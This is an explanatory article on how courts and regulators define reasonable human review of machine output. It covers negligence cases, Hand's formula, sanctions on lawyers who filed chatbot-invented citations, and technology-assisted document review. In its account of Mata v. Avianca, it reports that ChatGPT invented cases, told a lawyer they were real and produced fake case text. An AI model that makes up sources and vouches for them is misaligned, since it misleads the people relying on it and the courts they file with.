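# How courts and regulators decide what counts as reasonable human review of machine output

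## What does the law ask of a person who checks a machine, and who decides?

Human review of machine output means having a person check, supervise or approve what a machine produces for people to act on, such as a mark on a scan, a credit score, a draft contract or a steering command. The reviewer is the person the law expects to look at the output. If the reviewer lets a wrong output through, a court or regulator may have to decide how closely they should have looked. No single statute in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union answers this for every setting. Courts and regulators rely mostly on negligence law, the rules on signed court papers and data protection law.

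A Virginia hospital case shows how the problem arises. On April 5, 2016, a surgeon, Alexandria Booth, removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea, and ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. She entered the order in the hospital's Cerner software at 4:34 p.m., and the entry screen gave that as the start time. But one of her menu choices, "once", had triggered a hospital default that moved the start to 10:00 the next morning. The new start time appeared on a second screen, in the last of 30 orders awaiting her signature, but that screen showed the details of only the first few orders unless she scrolled down. The software let her sign all 30 as a group, and she did. At about 10:30 the next morning, she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage, which both sides later agreed that continuous monitoring would have prevented.

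Taylor's grandmother settled her claims against the hospital and the surgeon's employer, so no court ruled on whether Booth had been careless. The suit against Cerner continued, and in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), two of three judges on the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent it back for trial. They held that a jury could fault a screen that let doctors approve orders without seeing them, and pointed to a 2009 complaint from a doctor elsewhere whose order had been moved to the following morning. Judge Wilkinson dissented. He saw "a simple, classic case of negligence", because hospital staff had used the software for six years without mishap and Booth had missed the correct time shown on the summary screen.

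### Carelessness, certification and who took the decision

Courts and regulators ask three different questions about a reviewer, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The negligence question is whether the reviewer was careless and whether the carelessness hurt someone. Injured patients, clients and road users bring it.

The certification question is whether a person made a reasonable inquiry before vouching for something. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its contents rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The judge can punish a lawyer who files without that inquiry, even if nobody was injured.

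Whether a human made the decision at all is a separate legal question from whether that person took care. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing, and the UK test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". A correct result can be unlawful if the person named as the decision-maker had no real part in it. An official who studies a file for an hour and decides personally can still be careless.

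Each applies differently to Booth's signature. In negligence, the question is whether a competent surgeon would have scrolled through all 30 orders. If she had certified that she had read every line, the certificate would have been false whatever happened to Taylor. As for who decided, she chose the monitoring, but the hour was set by default.

### Duty, breach and causation

*The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) sets out the four elements of a negligence claim in American law: the plaintiff suffered an injury, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to act with care, the defendant breached that duty, and the breach caused the injury. Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, and anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty to take reasonable care. Juries normally decide whether the defendant breached the duty. They compare the defendant's conduct with the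 standard of care, which is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Because jurors judge conduct and not state of mind, a reviewer's good intentions are not a defense.

Causation can be hard to prove when the defendant's job was to catch somebody else's mistake, because the plaintiff has to show that a proper check would have changed the outcome. Wilkinson doubted this in Taylor's case because hospital staff might have ignored a correct order from Booth too. They had failed to act on a separate handwritten note from the anesthesiologist calling for the same monitoring, and they had skipped a check of Taylor's vital signs. The majority relied on the Virginia rule that one injury can have several legal causes. Under that rule, Cerner could avoid liability by blaming Booth only if its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree". By the same rule,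 a badly designed screen does not by itself excuse a careless reviewer.

### The professional standard and the people who fill it in

Courts compare a professional with a competent member of the same profession. English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may reject that body of opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis.

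The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, extended the same approach to AI in July 2026. As Legal Futures (2026) reported in *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the taskforce considers a professional who "fails to exercise oversight" of an AI system's outputs likely to be negligent. A professional can also be negligent for not using AI, for instance a solicitor who never suggests an AI-assisted tool to a client with a huge volume of documents to review. The taskforce judges both whether and how a professional should have used a tool by what a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have done, and it looks to professional bodies' guidance and expert evidence to establish that. The statement does not bind judges, though the law firm Mills & Reeve, in *FutureProof* (2026), expects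 it to be influential.

Many people help shape the standard. In the United States, jurors have the largest role, and they get little help. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, found that model jury instructions typically use the phrase "reasonable person" without defining it, while appeal judges typically explain negligence in terms of costs and benefits. In England, a judge nearly always decides alone.

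Expert witnesses tell the judge or jury what competent practice looks like, and regulators and industry bodies supply documents for the experts to cite. In the Cerner litigation, one of the grandmother's experts relied on a usability protocol from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and another relied on the usability standard of a non-profit health technology society. The trial judge rejected both, partly because Cerner's software had passed a separate federal certification program. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, holding that under Virginia law a plaintiff can prove bad design from any one of government standards, industry standards or what users reasonably expect. The ruling concerned a manufacturer, but it shows that a regulator's approval may do little to settle a case.

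Manufacturers help set the standard through their manuals and warnings. Virginia law requires a maker to warn of dangers it knows or has reason to know about, unless the user knew of them or they were obvious. Booth said she had no idea that a default could override her start time. If Cerner had told her, her failure to look would have been much harder to defend. A maker therefore has its own reason to write that the user must verify everything. A court can treat such an instruction as evidence of what care requires without treating it as conclusive.

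### How far common practice protects a reviewer

Most of this evidence is about custom, meaning what people in the trade ordinarily do. The classic decision on the limits of custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather looked fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A radio forecast that evening predicted fresh to strong winds, but neither tug carried a proper receiving set, and two barges sank in the gale that followed. Carriers did not customarily supply radios; they relied on crews to bring their own. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs unseaworthy anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and "Courts must in the end say what is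 required". By that reasoning, a firm that approves machine output without reading it cannot defend itself by proving that its competitors do the same.

Judges have traditionally given doctors more protection than tug owners. The best-known exception is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost part of her vision to glaucoma after her ophthalmologists failed to measure the pressure in her eyes in time. Their profession did not call for routine tests on patients under 40. About one in 25,000 patients in that age group has the disease. The court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, which means that the judges decided the point themselves instead of leaving it to a jury. They said the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and involved no judgment. Justice Utter agreed with the result in a concurring opinion, but he was troubled by putting a "stigma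 of moral blame" on doctors who had taken all the precautions their profession prescribed.

Few courts followed Washington's decision in *Helling*. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law judges often adopt, has since moved partly in the same direction. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) reports that the Institute's 2024 revision defines reasonable medical care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent, and accepts that juries can sometimes override customary practice. Aaron and colleagues caution that, for now, many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice. A doctor who reviews machine output the way most colleagues do is therefore fairly safe from liability, though less so than a generation ago. The reasoning in *Helling* applies most strongly when the missing check is quick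 and gives a definite answer, such as looking up whether a cited case exists. It has less force for most review of machine output, which takes time and judgment.

### Hand's formula and the shrinking check

Fifteen years after the tug case, Hand offered a test for how much care is due when custom does not settle it. The dispute was about how much watching a person owes. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could not have prevented the breakaway, because the men who retied the barge's lines would have ignored him. But he could have found the leak and called over two tugs with pumps. His absence therefore counted only toward the loss from the sinking, and the barge's owner had to bear a third of that loss.

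To decide whether the bargee should have been there, Hand named three quantities in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947): the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. With barges shifting constantly in a crowded wartime harbor, Hand thought it fair to require a bargee aboard during working hours. He left the nights open and remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

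For review of machine output, P is the chance that an output is wrong multiplied by the chance that the reviewer would catch the error. Suppose a check costs 10 dollars and catches 80 percent of errors, and each error does 20,000 dollars of harm. If one output in 200 is wrong, the check prevents 1/200 × 0.8 × 20,000 = 80 dollars of expected harm, so the reviewer is required to make it. If the machine improves until one output in 4,000 is wrong, the same check prevents 4 dollars of expected harm and is no longer required. The cost of the check equals the expected harm it prevents when one output in 1,600 is wrong. The law can therefore require less review as machines improve, even though each remaining error does as much harm as before.

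That conclusion depends on the other numbers staying the same. If each error does a million dollars of harm, the check prevents 200 dollars of expected harm per output even when only one output in 4,000 is wrong. *Helling* fits this pattern. A five-dollar test that never misses is worth giving to 25,000 people if preventing one case of lost sight is worth more than 125,000 dollars. Risk also varies between outputs, so where a reviewer can tell which ones are risky, those may need a check even if the typical output does not.

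Oddly, the worse people are at spotting errors, the less checking they owe. If their catch rate drops from 80 to 20 percent, the error rate at which they must check rises from one in 1,600 to one in 400. The sensible response is to work out what another precaution, such as a redesigned screen, would cost.

Judges seldom have figures like these, but they did in the First Circuit case *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (1988). The bank examined the signatures on only a small random share of customers' checks, and a customer who had lost money to forgeries argued that it should have examined them all. The court ruled for the bank. Examining every signature would have cost about $125,000 more a year and stopped few, if any, more forgeries.

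Scholars dispute how well the formula describes ordinary cases. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that courts rarely use it and that it almost never explains the results, which depend on people's rights and their relationships to one another. Jurors seem to follow the formula only in part. Jaeger gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that spelled out B, P and L. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost, as Hand's test predicts. But they also judged defendants more harshly when the risk was higher, and especially when harm was more probable, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This persisted when they were told what the cost-benefit calculation recommended. If the same holds for reviewing machine output, a person who skips an expensive check on an error-prone machine may lose before a jury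 even if the check wasn't worth its cost. A person who skips one on a very reliable machine may get some sympathy, although a real jury would also know that this particular output was wrong.

### Checking and the appearance of checking

The catch rate in the worked example was an assumption, and real reviewers may fall well short of it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine output without enough scrutiny, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Experimenters have studied it for decades, and have tested whether accountability reduces it. Calling an error automation bias does not settle whether the reviewer was at fault. Booth trusted the time on the entry screen, and a jury might have called that careless or might have thought any competent surgeon would have done the same.

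Genuine checking can change the result, because the reviewer examines the evidence and can and does depart from the output when it is wrong. A defensive ritual, such as a click, a signature or a log entry, is meant to show that review took place but adds little chance of catching an error. Judges questioned whether inspections were genuine long before computers. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the barge owners claimed they had used due diligence to make their vessels seaworthy, but Judge Hand dismissed their examinations of the pumps as "perfunctory".

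It can be hard to tell from a record whether the reviewer was trying to catch errors or only preparing for a lawsuit. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), advises clinicians to document why they chose an AI tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. A doctor who writes down the reasons for agreeing before making a decision may notice that the output doesn't fit the patient, but filling them in afterwards from a template catches nothing. Hand's formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it is expected to prevent, never requires a step that catches no errors, however small the burden, though the record may still be very useful to a reviewer who expects to be sued.

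## Can a lawyer blame the spellchecker or the chatbot?

Lawyers blamed software for errors in court papers long before they used chatbots to draft briefs. In 2006 Arthur Dudley, who practiced alone in Santa Cruz, California, filed an appeal brief in which he meant to use the Latin phrase "sua sponte", which describes a court acting on its own initiative. His word processor replaced it with "sea sponge" at least five times, according to the blog post *The Sea Sponge brief*. The justices read that a trial court "must instruct sea sponge on any defense". In *Solo's Errant Spell-Check Causes 'Sea Sponge' Invasion*, McKee (2006) quoted Dudley's explanation that "Spell check did not have sua sponte in it." He told the court there had been a "glitch" and which words to substitute, according to Language Hat's *Must be given sea sponge*. His intended meaning was obvious, and he seems to have faced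 no consequences beyond teasing from other lawyers.

Careless writing can reduce the fees a court awards a lawyer. Brian Puricelli, a Philadelphia lawyer, won a $430,000 verdict for a dismissed police officer and asked the court to make the city pay his fees at $300 an hour. In *Devore v. City of Philadelphia* (2004), Magistrate Judge Hart allowed that rate for his courtroom work but only $150 an hour for about 210 hours of writing. Puricelli had addressed his papers to the "Easter District of Pennsylvania" and left whole pages out of the complaint. He argued that his typos justified a cut of no more than $20 an hour. Hart replied that the errors went beyond typos and had caused the court considerable work.

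Four years later Puricelli asked another Philadelphia judge for $181,340, in a petition whose opening sentence contained eleven errors. In *McKenna v. City of Philadelphia*, Judge Ditter (2008) found that the petition's draft order would have made three people with no part in the case pay the fees. Puricelli's proposed jury instructions listed an "Officer Murphy" as a defendant, though the case involved no such person, probably because of cutting and pasting. Ditter allowed none of the 28.4 hours Puricelli claimed for those instructions and 7.6 of the 32.7 hours he claimed for the complaint. The Third Circuit upheld a final award of $27,178.75, though much of the reduction was due to claims his clients had lost rather than his carelessness.

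No court seems to have created a separate doctrine for spellcheckers. A Wisconsin lawyer, Patrick Hudec, came close to asking for one. A new secretary had printed an early draft from a computer file, and Hudec signed and filed it although it answered only one of the four claims against his client. The trial judge entered judgment against the client on the other three. On appeal, Hudec's side asked which mistakes deserve relief in the "new electronic age". In *Johnson v. Roma II* (2009), Presiding Judge Anderson answered that lawyers must attend to details whether they work with "a quill pen and foolscap" or a computer, and saw no reason for "different rules for computer-based errors". The client won the appeal, but only because Hudec had filed a corrected answer within the ordinary deadline. Hudec had to pay $500 for putting salacious and irrelevant material in his brief, not for filing the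 early draft. The court also sent its opinion to the state's lawyer regulator.

A spellchecker could not have caught most of these errors. The Oregon State Bar warns its members that the software will not flag an appeal based on "abusive discretion", because both words are spelled correctly. Running a spellcheck is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the document.

### What a signature certifies

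The trial judge in Hudec's case reasoned from his signature. Wisconsin's rule on signatures closely follows Rule 11, the federal rule that makes a signature a certificate of reasonable inquiry. Lawyers give that certificate when they sign or file a paper, or later argue from it, and it covers four things:

- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law;
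- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will have after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's facts have a reasonable basis.

A parallel provision, Rule 26(g), covers signatures on the documents and answers that the parties exchange before trial.

A lawyer's sincere belief does not satisfy Rule 11 unless the lawyer first made a reasonable inquiry. The judge may reprimand the lawyer, impose a fine or order the lawyer to pay the other side's costs, but the sanction must be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. Judges can also act on their own by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", meaning to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Judges have used such orders in most of the cases about invented citations.

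A lawyer who signs a filing remains responsible for it even if someone or something else helped prepare it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court read the rule as placing a personal duty on the individual who signs, and so refused to let a judge sanction the signer's firm. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in ordinary cases, without releasing the signer. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, later applied the same idea to an appeal brief. Lawyer Jordan Hoffman had let his client write and submit the incoherent 86-page document over his electronic signature. Hoffman had to pay the other side's attorney fees and double costs, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer who allowed client to write appeals brief is sanctioned*.

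### Invented citations

Generative AI made it easy to file errors more serious than typos. A chatbot can invent a court decision, with a case name, reference number and quotation that all look right. Such inventions are called hallucinations.

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in New York. Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases. Seven of the cases it cited did not exist. Schwartz had tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Castel did not object to lawyers using AI for help, but he held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Because he had raised the matter himself, precedent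 in his circuit allowed him to sanction them only if he found bad faith. He based that finding on the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" of the truth and their misleading statements afterwards.

Castel attached the text of one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported the text, with working links to other fake cases, and took some days to remove it.

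In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest voluntary body of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which gives nonbinding advice on generative AI. How much checking a lawyer should do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not reread all of them if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a sample and found its summaries accurate. The opinion makes no such allowance for court filings, where lawyers must review the output, including citations, and correct the errors.

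The English High Court reached much the same position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI and said she had taken them from her own list of authorities. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately invented the cases or used AI and lied about it. In the second, an £89 million claim against a bank, a solicitor had filed material citing 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking.

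Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the High Court's judgment, said lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they used the AI themselves or are relying on someone who did. She compared this to relying on a trainee's work. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law center that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found Forey's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but chose not to start them.

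American judges have since rejected most of the ways a signer might shift the blame. In a discrimination suit against Costco, a lawyer said he had hired a more experienced contract attorney to draft a brief and did not know the man had used a specialist legal AI tool. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Quality of Counsel's Filings Further Deteriorated* reproduces the ruling, in which Magistrate Judge Vaughan found that the lawyer had not given the brief any "meaningful scrutiny". She reprimanded him publicly, fined him $3,000 and made him pay part of the other side's expenses, which came to over $3,200. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama case, a lawyer at a large and well-regarded firm added five citations that ChatGPT had made up to two motions, and his colleagues did not check them. The judge reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state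 bar.

Using a product made for lawyers has not protected them either. National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) describes a brief before Judge Mehta in Washington, D.C., in which all nine citations were wrong. The lawyer had used two writing assistants, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, along with the Lexis citation checker. Mehta called the failure to verify reckless and ordered the lawyer to pay the opponent's fees and costs. Such writing assistants began as spelling and grammar checkers, so the distinction between a spellchecker and a chatbot has largely disappeared.

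The excuse that worked poorly for Hudec also failed for lawyers representing Mike Lindell, the chief executive of the bedding company MyPillow. They said that one of them had filed a draft instead of a version they had "carefully cite-checked and edited", but Judge Wang sanctioned them, as ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation* reported. After she questioned them, one of the lawyers had quietly corrected citations to other nonexistent cases in a second lawsuit.

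Two federal appeals courts set out the duty at length in early 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit about a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She did not admit using AI until the judges asked her directly. She described no steps she had taken to verify the brief, so the judges concluded she had taken none. They fined her $2,500.

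A month later, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, Judge Bush (2026), writing for the Sixth Circuit, listed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact by two lawyers. The court had told them to supply copies of every case they cited and explain how they had checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because a judge had not signed it. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and both together to pay their opponents' full legal fees on appeal and double costs, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The court never found that they had used AI and did not need to, because it adopted a California court's statement that a lawyer must personally have "read and verified" every citation in a filing, wherever the citation came from.

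### Why the standard is close to absolute

Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and judges normally allow for deadlines, cost and the difficulty of the question. But they have come close to requiring lawyers to look up every citation, whatever the circumstances.

Part of the reason is cost. Suppose a lawyer who bills $300 an hour takes three minutes to look up a case in a reliable database. The search costs $15 and will reveal almost every invented case. If an invented citation costs the court and the opponent $3,000, by Hand's formula the search is worth making whenever more than one citation in 200 is fake. AI tools have often done far worse. The UNC librarians cite a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in products sold for legal research.

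A lawyer's failure to check is also unusually easy to prove. A judge can search for *Varghese* and find nothing. A lawyer who had searched would have found nothing too, so the error itself is strong evidence that nobody checked. It is harder to decide whether a surgeon looked carefully enough at a screen, because the judge needs expert witnesses and has to guard against hindsight. It is also clear who is responsible for a filing, because a lawyer signed it.

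If AI tools improved until one citation in 10,000 was fake, the $15 search would prevent only 30 cents of expected harm, and under Hand's formula lawyers would no longer have to run it. Judges enforcing Rule 11 have shown no sign of accepting a low error rate as a reason to skip the search. Vaughan wrote that even if AI one day becomes faultless, a "flawless brief will only have meaning because the signature at the bottom does". In her view, the signer gives the court a personal assurance that a low error rate can't replace.

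The standard is less strict when the cited case exists. Checking a quotation requires finding the passage, and checking whether a decision supports an argument requires reading it and making a judgment on which honest lawyers differ. For this reason, Bush left typos and "sloppy citations" out of his count. Before chatbots, a Wisconsin appeals court fined a lawyer only $100 for a citation so garbled that the judges struggled to find the real case, as ABA Journal's *Lawyer Fined $100 for Getting a Case Citation Wrong* reported. But catching hallucinations increasingly requires these harder checks. Elrod observed that they now often take the form of false quotations from real cases or false accounts of what those cases decided, and merely confirming that a case exists would not have saved Hersh.

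The penalty varies much more than the duty. An associate at the firm Buchalter used AI for "wordsmithing" and filed a document that cited a nonexistent case. The judge imposed no formal sanction after the associate accepted blame and the firm promised training, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, is at the other extreme. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a brief in that case with 13 fake citations and invented quotations from eight real cases. The defendant's lawyer included more false citations in his reply when the judge ordered him to explain. In February 2026 she imposed a "case-ending" sanction, as Cole (2026) calls it in *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, and the client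 lost by default. Much of the punishment in these cases is for what lawyers did after someone noticed the errors. Elrod's court said it would probably have been more lenient if Hersh had been candid.

### Have the penalties worked?

They have not stopped the problem. The software developer Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled that he had expected the publicity around *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used list of court decisions about hallucinated material. His list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States.

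Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, whom no bar regulator can discipline. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, sorted Charlotin's entries and found 587 that involved US lawyers:

| Year | Entries involving US lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

These counts of decisions do not show how often lawyers file fake citations. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track all fake citations. Some entries record only warnings. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI, so the share containing fakes could have fallen while the number of cases rose. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fakes. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the rise, because better detection would also have turned up more old cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is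 weak, because hardly anyone goes back to check the citations in a closed case.

The number of entries involving lawyers seems to be growing more slowly. It rose roughly fifteenfold in 2025, but at the pace of the first nine months, 2026 would end with about 460 entries, a little over twice the 2025 figure. Penalties may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may better tools, and some 2026 decisions had probably not reached the list by October.

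Fines alone give a careless lawyer little reason to change. Checking 40 citations at three minutes each takes two hours, or $600 of time at $300 an hour. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that recorded a sum of money. A lawyer who cared only about that sum would check only if the chance of filing a fake citation and having to pay for it was above one in five. Few lawyers care only about the fine, because a public reprimand can cost far more in lost clients. Vaquill AI counted professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 entries. But neither fines nor sanctions deter lawyers who do not realize they are taking a risk, such as the one in the Costco case who did not know that his contract attorney used AI.

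Some judges have concluded that penalties must rise. According to Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*, the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* said that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach*, a commentary from an organization for electronic discovery professionals, argues instead for a consistent scale of sanctions that deters without overreacting. The default in *Flycatcher* shows the danger of harsher sanctions, because it penalized a client who had not written the brief.

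### Does a certificate make anyone check?

Another response is to make lawyers state in writing that they used no AI or that they checked what it produced. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued an early order of this kind in May 2023, shortly after the news about *Mata* broke. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule and received 13 comments, many of which objected that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website. Florida's Supreme Court, however, decided in May 2026 to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

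Supporters can point out that lawyers who would not otherwise think to check may do so if they are asked a specific question when they file. The question also gives notice to people without lawyers, many of whom have never heard of Rule 11. If the certificate is false, the judge doesn't have to discuss what a reasonable inquiry would have been.

The main objection is that a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it will also sign a certificate without reading it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a ruling about a lawyer named Castro, who had assured his opponents by email that he opened every case in Westlaw and compared each quotation "word-for-word to the official reporter". The judge found so many misrepresentations in his filings that the judge did not believe the assurance. Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use has another weakness, since they may not know they used it. The lawyer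 in the Costco case could honestly have certified that his brief was written without AI, and a lawyer who runs a draft through a grammar checker may not think of the checker as AI.

The available counts cannot settle the argument, because cases kept rising in the Fifth Circuit after it rejected the certificate but also rose elsewhere, and Charlotin does not record whether each court required one. The objection does seem right about statements that only disclose AI use, because they don't show whether anyone read the cases. Florida's wording is better, since it concerns the citations and applies whatever tool the lawyer used, but a lawyer can still comply without opening any of the cases. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyers to produce a copy of every authority from Westlaw or Lexis and highlight the passages they had quoted. That order was harder to satisfy with a signature,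 because nobody can produce such a copy of a case that does not exist.

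## How did courts come to accept sampling in place of reading every document?

Lawyers have to sign for the document searches they run at an opponent's request, just as they do for the cases they cite. A lawyer who cites ten cases can open them all, but reading ten million emails at 50 an hour would take one person about 100 working years.

The search is part of discovery, the stage of an American civil lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other before trial. A request might cover every document about a company's meetings with its competitors. The company's lawyers collect files from "custodians", the employees likely to have such documents. They search those files for "responsive" documents, meaning those that fit the request (in practice, the relevant ones). They hold back any that the law lets them keep confidential, such as legal advice, and hand over, or "produce",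 the rest.

Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies after "a reasonable inquiry" that it follows the rules, has no improper purpose and imposes no undue burden or expense, given the needs of the case and the money at stake. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, point out that another rule treats an incomplete answer as a failure to answer. Lawyers therefore have to weigh completeness against cost, and nothing in Rule 26(g) requires them to read every document.

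### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) lets people read part of a collection while software classifies the rest. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, set out a typical procedure. Francis, a retired magistrate judge, was advising a Pennsylvania federal court on a suit that accused chemical makers of conspiring to raise prices. Five of the makers had collected more than 10 million documents and proposed to search them like this:

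1. Lawyers run search terms over the collected files and remove items the software can't handle, such as video. The documents that remain are the review set.
2. They read a random sample of the review set to estimate how many relevant documents it contains. If 72 of 2,400 sampled documents are relevant, so are about 3 percent of the set, or 3,000 documents out of 100,000.
3. Reviewers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. From those labels the software works out a score for every other document and ranks them by how likely they are to be relevant.
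4. Reviewers read down the ranking until they have found a target share of the relevant documents they expect. The chemical makers chose 70 percent, which would be 2,100 of the 3,000.
5. Reviewers read a random sample of what lies below the cut-off, to estimate how much they have missed. If they have missed too much, they go back to step 4.

In the older form, TAR 1.0, lawyers train the software on a fixed "seed set" and then apply it to everything else. In the newer form, TAR 2.0 or continuous active learning, the software updates its ranking as reviewers work. Relevant documents become scarcer in later batches, so reviewers can see when they are finding too few to justify reading further. In both forms, nobody reads most of the documents below the cut-off.

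A sample of 2,400 sounds small for a collection of millions, but the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size. To estimate a percentage to within 2 points, 95 times in 100, a reviewer needs at most

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401 documents

whether the pile holds 100,000 or 10 million.

### How a low elusion rate can hide a poor search

Lawyers use two measures of what a search missed. Recall is the share of all truly relevant documents that the search found. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that were in fact relevant. If a search found R relevant documents and missed E, then

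recall = R / (R + E)

and E is the elusion rate multiplied by the size of the discard pile.

Suppose lawyers search 200,000 documents, find 3,000 relevant ones and discard the other 197,000. A sample of the discard pile shows elusion of 1 percent, which means that about 1,970 of the discarded documents are relevant. Despite the low elusion rate, the search found only 3,000 of about 4,970 relevant documents, a recall of about 60 percent.

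Elusion is low here mainly because relevant documents are rare. If the lawyers had discarded the whole collection, elusion would have been only 2.5 percent, but recall would have been zero. To claim 80 percent recall after finding 3,000 relevant documents, they would need elusion below 0.4 percent. Francis gave an example in which the search found 2,100 relevant documents and 5 percent of the 30,000 discarded documents were relevant. Recall was 58 percent, almost the same as in the first example, although elusion was five times as high. An elusion rate is therefore of little use without the size of the discard pile and the number of relevant documents found.

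The estimate is also rougher than it looks. In a sample of 2,400, elusion of 1 percent means reviewers found 24 relevant documents. Allowing for chance, the full pile could contain from about 1,300 to 2,900 relevant documents, which puts recall somewhere between 51 and 70 percent. With a single sample of that size, reviewers can't reliably distinguish a search that met a 70 percent target from one that found only half of the relevant documents.

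### How accurate was manual review?

Many lawyers assumed that having a person read every document was the safest method. Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist, collected evidence against this. In one study, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a telecommunications merger. The teams agreed on only 28 percent of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. In an older study of keyword searching, skilled paralegals believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant documents but had found only 20 percent.

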